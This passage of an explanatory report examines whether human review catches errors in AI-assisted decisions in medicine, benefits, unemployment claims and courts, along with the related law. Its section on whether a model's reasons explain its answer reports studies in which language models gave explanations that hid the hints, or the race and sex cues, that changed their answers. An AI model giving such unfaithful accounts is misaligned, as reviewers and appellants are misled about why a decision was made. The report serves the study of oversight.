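Before choosing, some participants took a test of unconscious racial associations, which some workplace bias training also uses. The paper reports that taking the test led to a 13% increase in the selection of candidates who went against racial stereotypes. But none of the direct comparisons between groups was statistically significant, so this is weak evidence that such training works as a safeguard.

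### Physicians and wrong advice

Training in AI didn't fully protect physicians from a model's errors in a randomised trial held in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that all 44 participants had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the physicians got the original recommendations, and the other half got versions in which the researchers had planted errors in three of the six cases.

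Physicians given the original recommendations averaged 84.9%, and those given the altered ones averaged 73.3%. After adjustment, the gap was 14 points. If the whole gap came from the three altered cases, it was about 28 points in those cases. But the trial had no group without AI, so part of the difference may come from losing good advice.

Physicians can also gain too little from advice that is better than their own judgment. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases with or without a language model. The median score was 76% for physicians with the model and 74% for those without it. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it.

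*AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which physicians diagnosed more accurately with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave a first or a second opinion. But physicians using AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone. These tests favour the model because a written case already contains the facts that a physician would otherwise have to get from the patient.

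### Caseworkers and unemployment adjudicators

The clearest evidence on both kinds of mistake comes from food aid. In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) gave 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles non-profits 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about eligibility. A control group of 31 answered without a chatbot, and the other 94 saw a chatbot suggestion with each question. The researchers prepared the suggestions in advance, so they could set the accuracy of each caseworker's chatbot between 53% and 100%.

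Caseworkers alone got 49% right. Suggestions that were 96–100% accurate raised this to 76%, and those that were 53–73% accurate raised it to 57%. On the 35 questions that appeared with a wrong suggestion for at least some caseworkers, the results were:

| Question | No suggestion | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75% | 85% | 30% |
| Medium | 54% | 79% | 22% |
| Hard | 22% | 68% | 13% |

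Wrong suggestions lowered accuracy most on easy questions, which most caseworkers would have answered correctly on their own. Even with nearly perfect chatbots, caseworkers got about a quarter of the questions wrong, mostly because they rejected correct suggestions. Caseworkers reported following the suggestions about 70% of the time, and this didn't change significantly with the chatbot's quality. Their estimates of the chatbot's accuracy were almost uncorrelated with its actual accuracy (r = 0.04).

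Nevada's referees should do better than the caseworkers in the study, because they specialise in one programme and can look up the law, which the caseworkers were asked not to do. But the study is still a reason to doubt that a reviewer would wrongly overturn only 2% of correct drafts.

The suggestions also saved almost no time. Caseworkers took a median of about 37 seconds per question with them and 38 without. Caseworkers in the study didn't have to write prompts, so a live chatbot might have slowed them down.

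Magesh and colleagues worked with eight unemployment adjudicators in Colorado on real past claims. Their system used Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024, to draft follow-up questions for the worker and the employer. The adjudicators could edit these questions, and the system didn't draft rulings. They worked with and without the system in alternating weeks and produced 788 drafts in total.

All eight called the system useful, but it saved only four seconds per claim on average, a difference that could be due to chance. On complicated claims, editing the draft used up the time the model had saved. The state's quality reviewers, who didn't know which drafts involved AI, didn't clearly prefer either kind.

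The same trial shows how an agency could be misled by comparing a tool only with its old records. A tool that beats those records, as Nevada hoped its tool would, may not beat the same staff given enough time. In 54% of comparisons, reviewers preferred the model's unedited questions to the ones the state had originally sent, and in 31% they preferred the originals. On that evidence alone, the agency might have bought the system. But the adjudicators' questions also beat the originals when they worked without AI, perhaps because they had no backlog or knew that someone was watching.

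### Judges

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed research on risk scores like COMPAS and found that the scores had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing, partly because judges often overrode them. Whether the overrides improved the decisions is mostly unknown. A judge may also find it easier to ignore a number than a finished draft with reasons, so these findings are only weak reassurance about language models.

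The largest study of a language model in court is *Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026). The researchers built JudgeGPT, an assistant based on Pakistani case law and statutes, and randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges to three groups. The first group got JudgeGPT and training designed for it, the second got JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law, and the third got only the general course.

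Courts resolved about 6.3% more cases a year in a district with a typical share of judges in the first group. Appeals fell slightly, and written opinions seemed to improve slightly. The targeted training led judges to use the assistant more to improve and summarise text and less to answer open-ended legal questions, where errors are harder to check.

This is good evidence that an assistant can speed up courts without an obvious loss of quality, but weaker evidence that judges catch errors, because the researchers didn't plant any. A litigant who loses because of a subtle mistake may not notice it or may be unable to afford an appeal, so a stable appeal rate doesn't rule out an increase in mistakes.

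Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, asked 7,651 people to judge the fairness of sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions. People generally consider a machine's decision less fair than a human's. Overall, this gap disappeared when a human reviewed the machine's recommendation, even if the human barely scrutinised it, but for some groups it closed only partly. A court can therefore gain most of the public trust that review brings without reviewing recommendations carefully, so public opinion may put little pressure on courts to find out whether review corrects wrong decisions.

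### What helped reviewers

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested a way to direct reviewers' attention. Seventy-two physicians with AI training reviewed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and the researchers planted serious errors in the recommendations for three of them. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with a traffic light and a rating for each recommendation. The ratings came from three language models from different families. Physicians who saw this information scored 7.6 points higher than those who did not, with a margin of error from 1.4 to 13.9.

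The warnings probably helped because they showed physicians which recommendations to doubt, something the caseworkers had been unable to judge. But researchers had inserted the errors, so the three rating models had no particular reason to make the same ones. Language models often share the errors they make on their own, so in practice the light could be green for a serious mistake.

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which detailed reasons helped radiologists make correct diagnoses. 101 American radiologists each read 20 cases, with no AI or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4. Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points over no AI. A diagnosis with little or no explanation raised it by 5.0 points and a list of five possible diagnoses by 2.5,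 but both of these gains could be due to chance.

The researchers conclude that reasons help physicians find the model's errors, but their other results don't fit this conclusion well. When GPT-4's diagnosis was wrong, radiologists followed it about 30% of the time when it gave step-by-step reasons and 25–31% of the time when it gave little or no explanation. The version with reasons was also right more often (80% of cases, compared with 75%). In cases where all versions were right or all were wrong, the reasons made no significant difference. The reasons may mainly have made radiologists more willing to accept correct advice, which is useful but doesn't correct the model's errors.

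When GPT-4 was wrong, showing radiologists a list of five answers did more harm than the other formats. They followed GPT-4's first choice 63–80% of the time, although one would expect alternatives to encourage doubt. An agency therefore can't choose a format by intuition. It needs to plant errors in some drafts and measure how many its own staff catch.

### Whether a model's reasons explain its answer

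Researchers call an explanation faithful if it describes what produced the model's answer. An explanation can be plausible without being faithful, but a reviewer who reads a model's reasons naturally assumes that they led to the outcome.

A language model produces each token from the text so far, so if a draft decision begins with "Appeal denied", the reasons that follow can't have caused that outcome. If the reasons come first, they can influence it, but so can anything else in the case file. Many recent models also reason at length before they start the draft, but their suppliers often show users only a summary of that reasoning.

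Researchers usually test faithfulness with a hint:

1. They ask a model a question and record its answer.
2. They ask again, with a hint that points to a different answer.
3. If the model switches to the hinted answer, they read its explanation to see whether it mentions the hint.

*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) tested whether two now-obsolete models, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, mentioned biases in the prompt when explaining their answers. In one version, the prompt included several worked examples in which the correct answer was always "A". The models then tended to choose "A" for the new question and wrote arguments for it. Of 426 explanations that supported a biased answer, only one mentioned the bias.

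Models that reason at length before answering did better, but their explanations still usually left out what had changed the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested six kinds of hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's explanation mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39%. Unfaithful explanations were longer on average than faithful ones, so detail is not a sign that an explanation is faithful.

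Later work in 2025 was somewhat more reassuring. Arcuschin and colleagues asked models pairs of opposite questions, such as whether A is north of B and whether B is north of A, and counted how often a model gave the same answer to both and argued for each. GPT-4o-mini did this on 13% of pairs, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so on only 0.04% when it reasoned first. The evaluation organisation METR repeated the hint test with hints too complicated to use without working through them, and the models almost always showed that work.

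These results could be explained by a model being able to act on a simple cue without writing anything down but needing written steps for a long calculation. If so, its stated reasons are most informative about tasks like applying an income rule to 14 months of payslips, and least informative about simple cues such as a name, a nationality or a clumsy sentence, which are the influences a reviewer most needs to know about. In the hiring experiment described earlier, Claude Sonnet 4's reasoning never mentioned race or sex on the résumés where changing them had changed its decision.

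Newer models have since surpassed all of these, and their stated reasons could be more or less faithful. An agency would need to run the hint test on its own model and files, for example by adding a note to a file that a colleague expects the claim to fail.

### Relying on those reasons

A reviewer can still use the reasons as a list of statements to check. If a draft says that a worker resigned on 3 May, she can check the date in the resignation letter. But confirming the reasons doesn't show that nothing else affected the outcome. A draft can also cite three true facts for refusing a claim and omit two for granting it, so she has to read the file for what the draft left out. That takes much of the time the draft was supposed to save.

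An appellant is at a disadvantage because she often sees only the stated reasons for a decision. In California's food aid programme, the county's notice is often the only public justification, according to *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025). The notice might say that her income is too high when the model was actually influenced by her confusing letter. If she proves that her income is low enough and the agency runs the corrected file through the same model, the agency may refuse her again and give a new reason.

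The reasons people give can also misrepresent how they decided. None of the judges in the war-crimes experiment mentioned sympathy for the defendant, although it apparently affected their decisions. But an agency can rerun a model a hundred times with one fact changed, which it can't do with a judge. The results would be better evidence for an appellant than the model's own account of its reasons. Having a person who hasn't seen the draft decide the case again would be better still.

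### How much appeals correct

Most people who receive a wrong decision don't appeal. In 2023, patients in Medicare plans run by private insurers appealed about 12% of refusals of prior authorisation, according to the health research organisation KFF. Insurers fully or partly reversed about 82% of the appealed refusals, so appeals changed fewer than 10% of all refusals.

People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so we can't assume that 82% of the other refusals were also wrong. But if even a quarter of them were, appeals corrected fewer than half of all wrong refusals. These figures cover all decisions, whether or not software was involved. A language model could help patients by drafting their appeals, but an insurer that used a similar model to review them might repeat the original mistake.

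### Legal rights to notice, explanation and review

The main laws give people different rights, and several had not yet taken effect by early December 2026.

| Law | Main rights | Start |
|---|---|---|
| EU, GDPR Article 22 | Human intervention and a chance to contest a solely automated decision | 2018 |
| UK, Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Information, human intervention and a chance to contest | February 2026 |
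| EU, AI Act (high-risk uses) | Notice, trained human oversight and an explanation of the system's role | 2 December 2027 |
| California privacy regulations | Notice, an explanation on request, and an opt-out or human appeal | 1 January 2027 for existing uses |
| Colorado AI Act of 2024 | Notice, reasons for a refusal, correction of data and an appeal | Postponed to 30 June 2026 to allow changes |

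Colorado's law was due to take effect in February 2026, but lawmakers delayed it so that they could revise it first. A rejected applicant there should check which version applies before relying on the law.

Most of these rights depend on how much a person contributed to the decision. Article 22 covers only decisions based solely on automated processing, though the SCHUFA judgment suggests that a person's signature won't always defeat the claim. The British test is whether there was "meaningful human involvement". California's test is the most specific, and requires that the person know how to interpret the output, review it with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

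California's test is sensible, but a rejected applicant would struggle to prove that no reviewer met it. Only the employer knows whether the recruiter spent ten minutes or four seconds on her application. If employers had to record how long each reviewer had an application open and how often they overruled the tool, applicants and regulators would have records to check. The regulations also apply only to businesses, not to California's courts or benefit offices.

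The British law lets organisations make most solely automated decisions with significant effects, if they provide the safeguards. Before it, they could do so only under a few exceptions. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health, religion and political opinions. Asylum files contain a lot of such data, so the tighter limits would probably cover a fully automated asylum decision. They don't stop the Home Office from giving caseworkers summaries, as long as the caseworkers are meaningfully involved in the decision.

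European law may also require more than a model's own account of its reasons. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a woman had been refused a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. It suggested that the company could explain how different data would have changed the result. A lender could produce such an explanation by rerunning its model with different data.

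The AI Act will require organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Providers will have to design the systems so that overseers can stay aware of automation bias. Awareness is a modest safeguard. The 44 physicians in Pakistan had trained to evaluate AI output and still did worse when it contained errors.

In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that an agency must offer a hearing before it cuts off someone's welfare payments, and that the decision-maker must state the reasons and the evidence relied on. These requirements apply whether or not software was involved, so a claimant doesn't have to prove that a model made the decision.

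### Who answers for a wrong decision

The person who signs a decision usually bears formal responsibility for it, even if the institution gave them little chance to find the error. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. A referee who has ten minutes to review each draft is in this position. Blaming her for a wrong ruling would let the agency keep setting the same pace.

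Judges are harder to hold responsible, because in the United States people generally can't sue them for damages over their rulings. That leaves appeal and professional discipline. A New York bill, S.10741, would strengthen discipline by making it misconduct for a judge to knowingly or recklessly include, rely on or adopt fabricated legal authority in a ruling, according to Post Journal's *New bill aims to keep AI out of court opinions* (2026). Using AI would not be misconduct in itself, so the bill is narrower than the article's headline suggests.

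The bill excludes good-faith interpretation, immaterial clerical slips and other immaterial errors that the judge can correct quickly without harm. It also would not cover a judge who signs a draft that cites real cases but leaves out half the evidence. The state's judicial conduct commission would have to consider how many authorities were fabricated, whether they affected the outcome, and what training and checks the judge had. State senator Michelle Hinchey introduced the bill recently and will have to reintroduce it in January if it doesn't pass before New York's two-year legislative term ends this month.

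Suppliers' rules mostly make their customers responsible for review. OpenAI's usage policy of October 2025 forbids automating high-stakes decisions without human review in sensitive areas, including employment, credit, insurance, medicine, law, migration and essential government services. Google's policy of December 2024 requires human supervision of automated decisions that could seriously harm people's rights. Anthropic's policy of September 2025 requires a qualified professional to review output before it is final in areas such as law, healthcare and hiring, but only for consumer services, not for services to other businesses. It also bars using Claude to make parole or sentencing decisions.

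As written, these policies are stricter than many laws. Taken literally, OpenAI's would rule out the later phases of Utah's prescription pilots if they ran on its models, because some patients would get a prescription that no physician had reviewed. But a company can change its policy at any time or grant a customer an exception, and none of the three policies sets a minimum standard for how thorough the review must be. The supplier usually can't see whether anyone read a draft before approving it, and a person who is refused a benefit has no contract with the supplier to enforce.
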